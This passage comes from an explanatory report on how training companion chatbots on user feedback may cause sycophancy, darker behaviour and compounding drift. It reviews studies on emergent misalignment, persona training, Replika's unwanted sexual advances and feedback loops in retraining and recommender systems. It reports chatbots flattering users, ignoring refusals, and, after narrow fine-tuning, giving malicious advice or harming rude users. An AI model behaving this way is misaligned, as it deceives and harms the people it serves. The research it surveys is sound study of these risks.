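Some of what looks like compliance is an improvement, as when Meta's characters stopped refusing harmless requests. Users may also reward agreement because their claims are correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined this in three public datasets of people's choices between replies. The researchers used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

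| User's claim | HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their results for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment support this, but Chatbot Arena visitors preferred agreement most strongly when the user's moral or personal claim was wrong. Of the three groups, these visitors are the most like companion-app users giving hearts, because they were real users choosing replies for themselves. The study is therefore more reassuring about trained annotators than about user reactions.

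The researchers analysed people's choices but did not train a model on them. This matters because training can amplify a weak preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case with unlimited data and concludes that sycophancy comes from the preferences, not from a failure of the reward model.

Replacing users with an AI judge does not guarantee better results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, that they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, and had a language model write grading rules for each. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. They then trained a small model with each set of rules and with an opposite set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The gap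 was small, but it had grown throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10.

Users recognise flattery. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones. But users who recognise flattery may still like it and give the reply a heart.

Differences between models are the best evidence that companies can limit compliance. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement in newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies on messages that invited inappropriate agreement. When the models had no information about the user, one agreed inappropriately in 0.18% of cases and another in 47.88%. Something in the training of the less compliant models evidently limits compliance, as OpenAI believed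 its main reward had done before the update it withdrew. Companies don't publish the details, so we can't tell how much user approval each model was trained on.

The same test shows that models still treat some users differently. On average, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The users in this test were invented too, and the results don't show that approval training caused the differences. But a short profile also allowed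 the chatbot in the simulation by Williams and colleagues to single out the users who would reward bad advice.

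## Does it make models darker?

Suppose another user casts Tobias as the jealous villain of a thriller. He blocks the heroine's way and tells her that nobody else will ever have her, and the user taps a heart. The log now contains a threat. Whether that matters depends on which of three claims we mean: that logs contain dark material, that training on them produces more of it in similar chats, or that the change spreads to unrelated behaviour, so that a homework helper built on the same model also becomes hostile. The evidence for each claim is quite different, though people often treat them as one.

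### Dark scenes in the logs

Companion logs contain dark material. Nearly a third of the Character.AI sessions that users donated to Zhang and colleagues included "risky and dark" role-play.

We can learn little about a model by counting dark scenes. A murder in a crime story, a user's memory of abuse and a character's unprompted threat can use similar words, but only the threat is a fault in the model. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. In a log, that exchange may look similar to an erotic scene that an adult asked for. If a company trains on both without checking who started the sexual content, its model may learn to write such scenes whether or not the user wants them.

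### Longer conversations or happier users?

Training can also make replies darker, even when the model copies no dark scenes, if the reward favours a harsher tone. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this with BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They used 3.1 million of its replies from August 2022 to January 2023 and treated the user's next message after each reply as a judgement of that reply.

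The researchers tried several signals. The simplest was whether the user answered at all. Others were whether the answer had at least 5 or at least 20 words, whether its sentiment was positive or at least not negative, and whether it expressed joy. Answers counted as positive or joyful only if they had at least five words, because the emotion-detection software worked poorly on very short messages.

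For each signal, Pang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the user's reaction from the conversation and the reply. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to a message, and the reward model picked one. As at Chai, the chat model did not change.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, with five people voting on each pair. The researchers used people for this because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 matched their own choice of the better reply in only 64.5% of cases. They used GPT-3.5 to label replies as controversial, unfriendly and so on, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

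| The reward model favours replies that get | Controversial | Unfriendly | Lead over ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no reward model) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Any answer | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| An answer of 5 or more words | 19.0% | 9.5% | +5.0 |
| An answer of 20 or more words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| A longer answer that isn't negative | 13.0% | 6.0% | +8.5 |
| A longer, positive answer | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 |
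| A longer, joyful answer | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

Favouring replies likely to get any answer at all produced controversial replies most often, and people didn't like the results any better than BlenderBot's ordinary replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen replies may have provoked users into writing back. Favouring replies likely to get a joyful answer halved the rate of controversial replies, and people preferred the results.

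Each percentage in the behaviour columns comes from only 200 replies. The rise in controversy from 17.0% to 24.5% could just about be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 15 points. The 16-point gap between the reward for any answer and the reward for joy is much too large to be chance. Pang and colleagues conclude that signals based on conversation length tend to increase both controversy and unfriendliness, but the reward for answers of 20 words or more left controversy unchanged. It is safer to conclude that the choice of signal matters a great deal and that merely getting an answer is a poor signal.

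The reward model's preference for controversy also seems to have been mild. If each of 20 candidates independently had a 17% chance of being controversial, about 98% of sets would contain at least one controversial reply. The true figure is lower, because controversial candidates cluster in conversations about touchy subjects. Still, a reward model that strongly preferred controversy would probably have selected controversial replies far more often than 24.5% of the time.

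Controversial replies aren't necessarily dark either. Pang and colleagues warn that suppressing them could prevent serious conversations about injustice or something bad that has happened to the user. For example, a joyful reply wouldn't suit someone who tells a companion about a bereavement.

BlenderBot was a small general chatbot, and the experiment covered only one round of selection. But Chai trained its reward model for continued chatting on almost the same signal as BlenderBot's reward for getting any answer, so it could have had the same side effect. The result also fits Meta's finding that training on hearts made its assistant more cheerful. However, the heart-trained models asked fewer follow-up questions, while all of Pang and colleagues' reward models made BlenderBot seek information more often.

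### Replika's unwanted advances

Replika is the best-known case of a companion that made sexual advances to people who didn't want them. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English Google Play reviews of the app, posted from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 possible complaints of sexual harassment, and human annotators confirmed 800.

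Of these reviews, some of which were written by children, 22.1% described persistent advances, often after the user had said no. Another 13.2% mentioned unwanted photos, or requests for photos of the user. In 10.6%, the app's safeguards had failed. The chatbot made advances even when users had chosen a friend or a brother as its role, told it to stop, or repeatedly downvoted its advances.

The reviews show that the problem was real, but not how common it was. Complaints of harassment peaked in December 2022, at 2.97% of that month's reviews. (The paper gives the year as 2023 at one point, but its data ends before then.) People who review an app are not a fair sample of its users. The annotators also checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not find complaints it had missed.

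The rise in complaints about Replika has several possible causes, which overlap. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that by August 2021 the app used its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. The researchers think this less constrained model may have contributed. One reviewer reasoned similarly that if the chatbot learned from its conversations, its users must have corrupted it.

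Votes could have this effect even if most users disliked the advances. Suppose 30% of an app's users enjoy flirting and upvote 10% of the flirtatious replies they get. The other 70% dislike it but downvote only 3% of such replies, because many of them leave instead. Out of 1,000 flirtatious replies spread evenly among the users, 30 get an upvote and 21 a downvote. If the company trained its chatbot on upvotes minus downvotes, the chatbot would become more flirtatious.

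It is not known whether this happened at Replika, because Namvarpour and colleagues had no access to its logs, votes or training data. Complaints also predate the app's use of GPT-2 and GPT-3, as they began in 2017. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars could first send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars, and peaked in the month when male avatars could send them too.

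Product design is the best-supported cause of at least some of the complaints. In 11.6% of the reviews, users described a sales tactic in which the chatbot started a romantic or sexual exchange and the app then asked them to pay to continue. Some received a blurred photo, followed by an advertisement for the premium plan. The paywall must have come from the company, because a chat model can't acquire one by imitating its users. After Italy's data protection authority banned the app from using Italians' personal data, the developers restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell sharply. So the company could reduce the behaviour by changing the product, but this doesn't explain why the chatbot ignored refusals in the first place.

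### Unsafe text in AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, players type what their character does and a language model continues the story. In early 2021, the game's maker, Latitude, learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. According to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database, players typed words that caused the game to generate such scenes. OpenAI, which supplied the model, demanded immediate action.

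Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*. Players complained that it flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes many harmless scenes the filter flagged and scenes it should have flagged but missed.

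*OpenAI and Filters*, a later account from Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, attributes much of the game's unsafe content to training data, although players seemed to be to blame at first. Players discovered unsafe text in the data that Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data. As a result, the game kept writing unsafe material into stories, and Latitude banned some players for content they hadn't written.

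The evidence that the original training text was the cause is much stronger for Latitude than for Replika, because Latitude inspected its own data and admitted the mistake. But Latitude doesn't trace the unsafe text to players' logs or ratings, so the case is not evidence that user feedback made the game darker. Latitude also published no figures on how often the model produced such content before and after the cleanup, and some players asked for that content.

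The case also shows that nobody can tell from a stored story alone whether the player wanted an abusive scene or the model introduced it. Latitude's automatic system sometimes punished players for what the model wrote. A company that trained on such stories could make the same mistake and treat the model's faults as its customers' preferences.

### Learning to play villains

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of dark training data. For *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues labeled 21 of the 95 characters in a collection of role-play dialogues as villains. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures in which villains supplied between 0% and 50% of the dialogue.

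As the villains' share rose, the model got better at role-play, including knowing its characters and matching their style. It also did steadily worse on two groups of safety questions, one about offensive language and the other about unfairness and bias. This is fairly direct evidence that villain dialogue has a downside, but the questions were multiple-choice, so they tested whether the model recognised offensive or biased content, not whether it produced it. Tang and colleagues also found that villains were most likely to give unsafe replies when a user's question fitted their story, as when someone asks the Joker how to build a bomb.

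Pleasant characters can weaken a model's safety training too. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) tested role-play fine-tuning with ten characters. Models that learned to play Stephen Hawking became worse at refusing harmful requests, as did models that learned to play Gaston, the bully from *Beauty and the Beast*. Removing villains from the training data would not be enough to prevent this. A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more hostile, however.

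Training on acceptable answers can still lead a model to give unacceptable ones if it carries a habit from one context to another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 appropriate answers on topics such as choosing farm animals by sex. When the models were asked about fairness between men and women, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. In another experiment, models trained to recommend sharing research data or code became more willing to recommend sharing people's private data.

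The damage mostly stayed within the neighbouring topic. On a standard test for broad misbehaviour, no model gave bad answers more than 2% of the time. Mixing in examples from the affected topic reliably helped, but general safety examples didn't, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one.

A similar process could explain how training on acceptable erotic role-play leads a model to make unwanted advances. A seductive reply suits a user who asked the chatbot to play a lover but not one who asked it to play a brother, and the two conversations may otherwise be much alike. Bakman and colleagues did not test this. Their test questions closely resembled the training examples, and rewording the questions reduced the effect without removing it. But companion chats often closely resemble one another, so the risk may apply to them too.

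### Does the change reach unrelated behaviour?

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to argue for enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on other subjects. Later experiments produced similar results by training on harmful medical, legal and financial advice.

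Training on villainous characters appears especially likely to make models behave badly. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on replies from an "evil" character behaved badly more often and more consistently than models trained on incorrect advice, even when the prompts were harmless. Their general abilities hardly declined.

Training on companion logs would differ from these experiments in several ways, most obviously because a company would usually mix dark scenes with much larger amounts of harmless conversation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found that the effect of mixed data depended on the share of bad examples. When a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misbehaviour completely.

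It also matters who wrote the text. The same study found that human-written data caused broad misbehaviour only when the trained model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated patterns linked to misbehaviour inside four models. It found stories about villains, accounts of coercive control and a few adult texts. The adult texts activated the patterns intensely when they involved dark role-play or forced submission.

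Training on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. After training on cleaned-up human texts, one of Google's Gemma 3 models gave misaligned answers at most 4.58% of the time, and nearly a third of the answers from the version with that rate were incoherent. Training on requests and replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, brought the misaligned share to 10.42%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. The misaligned share was 3.96% when random documents inspired the requests and replies, so both the dark content and the machine-written chat format contributed to the effect.

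In origin and format, companion logs are more like the harmful synthetic examples than the relatively harmless web pages. People write half of each conversation, but the replies that a new model learns to imitate mostly come from an earlier model and are already in chat format. Vetter and colleagues could not determine whether the chat format or the machine-written style caused the difference in harm.

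Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment spreads more to questions that resemble the training examples. Before training, they measured how far each question was from those examples in the model's internal representation of text. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, closer questions drew more "evil" answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Changing the format of the examples without changing their content, for instance by recasting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

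If the pattern holds for companion data, a model trained on manipulative chats would change most when users ask about relationships, loneliness or family quarrels, and least when they ask for help with a spreadsheet. A homework helper built on that model might seem normal until a pupil mentioned a fight with a friend.

However, small effects are hard to interpret. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Training on examples about unpopular tastes in art and music led to 5.88% of coherent answers being labelled "misaligned", and training on crude jokes and other scatological material led to 4.52%. In another check, the rate for a fixed set of answers varied from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on which AI judge scored them and how it treated borderline scores. If a model trained on erotica gave misaligned answers 5% of the time,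 we couldn't conclude that the sexual content was the cause, because any unusual training data might have had the same effect.

### Kind characters with bad habits

A model picks up habits more readily from characters who resemble its usual persona, so villains may not be the main danger. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on short stories about human characters and then chatting with the models in their ordinary assistant role.

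In all but 100 of a set of 6,000 stories, a helpful character gave good advice. In those 100, another character insulted the helper, who stayed friendly but gave subtly harmful advice. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The model therefore learned to sometimes respond to rudeness with harmful advice, even though 98% of the stories were harmless.

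In another experiment, researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn. The trained assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When instructed to be dismissive, the assistant showed the reverse pattern. The model had learned both quirks and used the one that fitted its role.

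These results suggest that Tobias the thriller villain could influence an assistant less than Tobias the devoted friend. The friend is warm, attentive and helpful, much like the assistant, and his bad habit might appear only when the user wants to leave or mentions a sister. The habit may not need to be explicit. In a further experiment, characters showed their dislike of spreadsheet work only through body language, and the assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. But all these stories were synthetic, and nobody has repeated the experiments with companion chats.

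Research suggests that training on romantic role-play pushes models towards compliance more than cruelty. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, compared a model's internal activity when a prompt told it to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, with its activity when a prompt told it to do the opposite. The difference gives a direction, or vector, for the trait. The study then estimated how far a training conversation would push the model in that direction by comparing the recorded reply with the one the model would have written.

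The researchers applied this method to real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored highly for sycophancy, including some that an AI judge had not recognised as a problem. Models trained on the highest-scoring chats were more sycophantic than models trained on random ones. A lover in a role-play usually agrees with the user, and a model trained on such scenes may learn to agree in other conversations too. These results don't show that romance made the models evil, or that every romantic chat makes a model more sycophantic.

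### Roles that stay roles

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary adult role-play makes a model darker. A consensual erotic scene isn't harmful in itself, and models can keep some of the distance that an actor keeps from a murderer he plays. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which statements it treats as true. After training to play a persona, the direction that separated truth from falsehood inside the model was almost unchanged, with a similarity to the original of about 0.97, where 1 means identical. After training that caused emergent misalignment, the similarity was about 0.58. The paper concludes that role-play mostly selects a persona, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. However, more intensive character training did begin to weaken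 a larger model's grasp of modern facts.

Li and colleagues also found that when they prompted a model to act evil, its evilness did not depend on how close the question was to any training data, unlike emergent misalignment. They argue that training on a narrow set of bad examples does not simply switch the model to an evil character. If so, a user asking for a villain in one chat is quite different from a company training a model on villainous replies.

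Emotional warmth needn't be harmful either. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the safety loss from empathetic training data to the way the examples usually combine warmth with compliance, not to empathy itself. In the paper, training on conversations built around less agreeable personas improved safety without adding harmful requests or explicit refusals. Companion logs probably contain mostly agreeable personas, since characters who are both loving and willing to disagree are less common than simply devoted ones.

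No published study seems to have trained a model on erotic or companion chats and then tested it for emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) gathers 49 training datasets from research on the subject, covering 19 domains. The domains it names include insecure code, medical advice, sycophancy, sports and taste in art, but not erotica or companionship.

A useful test would be to train three copies of the same model on equal amounts of data, one on consensual erotic role-play, one on role-play in which the character ignores a refusal, and one on equally unusual but harmless conversation. Researchers would then ask each copy for coding help, medical advice and advice about a family quarrel. If only the copy trained on ignored refusals behaved worse, coercion would be the likely cause. If all three did, the cause might just be unusual training data.

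## Does the skew grow with each round, and what do recommender systems show?

Suppose the company behind Tobias trains each new version of him on the replies that users liked from the previous version. This creates a feedback loop, in which each model shapes the behaviour that its successor is trained on. Even a slight preference for one kind of reply could then cause drift, a change in the model's behaviour that accumulates over several rounds of training.

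### How a small preference compounds

In the simplest model of this process, the next round's share of a kind of reply is its present share times how often the company keeps such replies, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%. If *p* is the share of dark replies and the company keeps them *w* times as often as others, their next share is

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 replies are dark, and the company keeps 30% of the dark ones but 20% of the rest, so *w* is 1.5. It keeps 15 dark replies and 190 others, so the dark share rises from 5% to 7.3%. If each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on and the company selects in the same way each round, the share reaches about 29% after five rounds and 75% after ten. Growth looks slow at first because each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the odds start at 1 to 19.

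A company can hold this back by adding some of the same original data, with its 5% of dark replies, to every round.

| Original data in each round | Dark share after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 75% | 100% |
| 10% | 22% | 49% | 72% |
| 25% | 14% | 23% | 34% |
| 50% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

The difference between a quarter and a half is large because selection multiplies the share of dark replies by about 1.5 while they are rare. If selected replies make up less than two thirds of the data, dilution cancels that growth (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), and dark replies stay uncommon.

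The figure of 1.5 is invented, but Pang and colleagues' experiment with BlenderBot gives a rough idea of real values. Choosing replies likely to get any answer multiplied the odds of a controversial reply by about 1.6, while choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer multiplied those odds by about 0.45. These estimates are noisy, but if *w* were 0.45 for dark replies, the same arithmetic would make them almost disappear within five rounds, so repeated selection does not inherently favour dark replies.

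### Theory of retraining on chosen outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when users pick one of several outputs and the next model trains on their picks. Midjourney, an image generator, works a little like this, since it offers four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. If users could choose among very many candidates, each output's share would change as follows:

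next share = present share × e^r / (average of e^r)

Here *r* is the output's reward, which measures how much users like it. This is the same model as the dark-reply model, and a *w* of 1.5 corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.4. The effect is weaker when users have fewer replies to choose from. A rare reply with that advantage becomes about 1.2 times as common each round if users choose between two replies, and 1.33 times if they choose among four.

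Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r keeps rising until all outputs have the same reward. It rises faster when rewards vary more, so the model drifts fastest when it writes some replies that users love and others that they feel indifferent to. Eventually, only the original model's best-liked outputs remain. Users may not want this result, even though their own choices produced it. Someone who likes Tobias's affectionate replies best may not want every reply to be affectionate.

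The researchers also found that, with very many candidates, *t* rounds of selection have the same result as one run of reinforcement learning with the penalty β set to 1/*t*. A single run with a low penalty can therefore change a model as much as several rounds of selection. Meta's heart experiment fits this, since training with the larger heart weight increased goodbyes more than a single round of selecting replies with hearts would have.

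To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues used a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round, the model made 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the object, the mixture still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. Rewarding warmth in a companion could similarly increase romance as a side effect, if romantic replies tend to be warm. When real pictures made up two thirds of the data in each round, the mixture stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off.

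Real users disagree about what they like, and *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds this disagreement to the theory. When users choose among many candidate outputs, an output's success depends on how strongly they favour it on average, so a few users with a strong preference can outweigh a majority who mildly dislike it. If nine in ten users keep possessive replies 0.9 times as often as other replies, and the remaining one in ten keep them six times as often, the average is 1.41. Because this is above 1, possessive replies spread while they are rare, even though most users would prefer fewer of them.

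Zhao and colleagues also proved that the loop settles at the same outcome, wherever it starts, if the share of fixed reference data exceeds 1 − 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of candidates. This threshold is half for two candidates and three quarters for four. A smaller share may be enough in practice, but the loop can still settle at a harmful outcome. With 10% original data, for example, the dark share in the table settles at 72%. Without any reference data, a slight change in what users like can lead to a completely different outcome.

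Both theories assume that the model doesn't change users' tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It treats users' preferences after each round as a weighted average of their previous preferences and what the new model typically produces. If the model trains only on users' choices, any kind of output can take over with a large enough head start, even if users didn't like it best at first, because they get used to it and then choose more of it. With enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same balance. Experiments with image generators and with GPT-2, a small language model trained on news, supported the theory.

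If companion users adapt in this way, an app's early versions could have a lasting influence. A possessive Tobias would attract users who like possessiveness and accustom others to it, and they would then give more hearts to possessive replies from later versions. New users who had never met him would counteract this, but the theory assumes a single set of preferences and leaves them out, along with other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines several models that train on generated data and influence one another, and finds that well-meant selection can then worsen alignment with users' preferences.

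### Do traits grow in real language models?

These theories treat a model as a list of outputs, each with a probability. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested real language models instead. They trained models to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, a mystical tone they called "bliss" and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". Each model then wrote the training data for the next. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth round or later.

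With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly persisted or faded. Each round started from the original model, so a trait could pass to the next round only through the generated replies. The "bliss" trait persisted for 20 rounds without growing. The simple model also predicts no growth here, because nobody selected some replies over others, so *w* was 1.

Traits grew in some runs, but small changes could remove the effect. The lucky trait grew when the researchers introduced it with 24 examples and faded when they used 26. In related experiments where models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

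Preference training gave a different result. The researchers used DPO with the newest model's replies as the good examples and the original model's replies as the bad ones, as if users always preferred the latest version. When each round continued from the previous model, the lucky and bliss traits often grew, in some runs until they reached an extreme. They mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and its growth stopped after the second round.

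A company that keeps updating one model may therefore see more drift than one that returns to an earlier model each time. But the DPO experiments didn't include sycophancy or real people's preferences, and users might stop preferring a trait once it became excessive. The writing also tended to deteriorate as a trait grew stronger. One model ended up producing little except emojis, which a company would surely notice.

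OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example from ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced much of the problem to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score replies higher when they mentioned these creatures.

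Replies written with the Nerdy instructions made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also increased in replies written without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. Some replies containing these mentions then entered the data for supervised fine-tuning, which could strengthen the habit further.

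OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than the model before it. This is good evidence that a habit rewarded in a small part of a product can reach everyone who uses the model and persist in the next one. It isn't evidence about hearts or thumbs-ups, because OpenAI designed the reward itself.

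### When dissatisfied users leave

In an earlier example, 1,000 people used the same version of Tobias, and those who found him uncomfortable left sooner. If the company then retrained him on the people who remained, he would suit the ones who had left even less. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process for any system that repeatedly learns from its own users. For each group,

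users next round = users now × fraction who stay + new users

The fraction of a group's users who stay falls as the system serves that group worse. Each new version minimises the average error across current users, so larger groups have more influence on it.

In an example adapted from the paper, Tobias's manner is scored from −1 for blunt to +1 for adoring. Half the users want him at −1 and half at +1. Their dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from where they want him, and a fraction e^(−dissatisfaction) of them stay. Tobias serves the average user best at 0, where 37% of each group stay.

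This balance is fair but unstable. If the second group happens to grow slightly larger, training moves Tobias slightly towards what that group wants. Its members then leave less often and the other group's members leave more often, so the imbalance grows by about 10% per round. Eventually Tobias is almost as adoring as the second group wants, and nearly everyone who wants him blunt leaves soon after arriving, even though equal numbers of new users join from both groups.

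Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar problem with a classifier that began with high accuracy for two groups of equal size. Random differences in accuracy eventually made the groups unequal, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from one of them.

Average satisfaction may hide this. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve as a badly served group shrinks, because its errors count for less in the average. The shrinking group also supplies less data, and *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that the resulting errors can widen the gap between groups.

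The evidence from people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets in African-American English or standard American English using an autocomplete tool. The tools had been trained on different mixtures of the two. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the tool, and the researchers used these answers to project what would happen over repeated rounds. With ordinary training, about 70% of the people assigned to African-American English would stay, compared with 85% under a method that gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors. Nobody used the tools over many rounds, so the projection depends on people doing what they said they would.

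### Simulations of recommender systems

Recommender systems have learned from their users' clicks, views and purchases for decades. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) distinguishes two feedback loops on the user's side. In an individual loop, recommendations reinforce a person's existing tastes. In a sampling loop, the system serves some groups badly and then gets less data from them, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' model.

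Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analysed the individual loop in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In a simple version, clicking on an item increases a user's interest in it, and seeing it without clicking reduces it. Someone with a slight interest clicks a little more often than not, so the interest tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely. The researchers call the process degenerate if interest can move without limit from where it started.

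They proved that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing an item indefinitely. The conditions are roughly that interest above some level has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level has a chance of falling further. In that case, the recommender can change only how fast it happens.

In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, recommenders chose from 100 items and showed the user five at a time. Items differed in how strongly they affected the user's interest and in which direction. Every recommender that tried to learn or exploit the user's interests soon narrowed to a handful of items. When a recommender chose at random, the user's interests still drifted, but much more slowly.

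Exploration, which means sometimes showing items other than the predicted favourites, generally slowed the process. But adding a little noise to a system that predicted interests perfectly made those interests become extreme faster, because the noise uncovered items whose appeal grew faster than the current favourites' did. Adding more noise slowed the process again. A growing catalogue also slowed it, and stopped it for some recommenders, because they no longer had to show the same item indefinitely.

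Variety in a companion's replies could stop Tobias from repeating one successful line, but it could also lead him to discover a more manipulative line that works better.

High ratings don't show whether a system has learned a user's taste or changed it. In the model in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), a user's taste moves towards items they like and away from items they dislike. A system can therefore pick almost anything the user mildly likes and show it repeatedly until it becomes a favourite. Suppose the match between user and item starts at 0.5, where 1 is perfect, and each viewing has an effect of 0.1 in the model's formula. The match rises to 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.97 after twenty. The ratings would be excellent because the system had changed the user's taste. The paper also shows that a system can keep tastes approximately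 steady by choosing a mixture of items, if the catalogue is varied enough.

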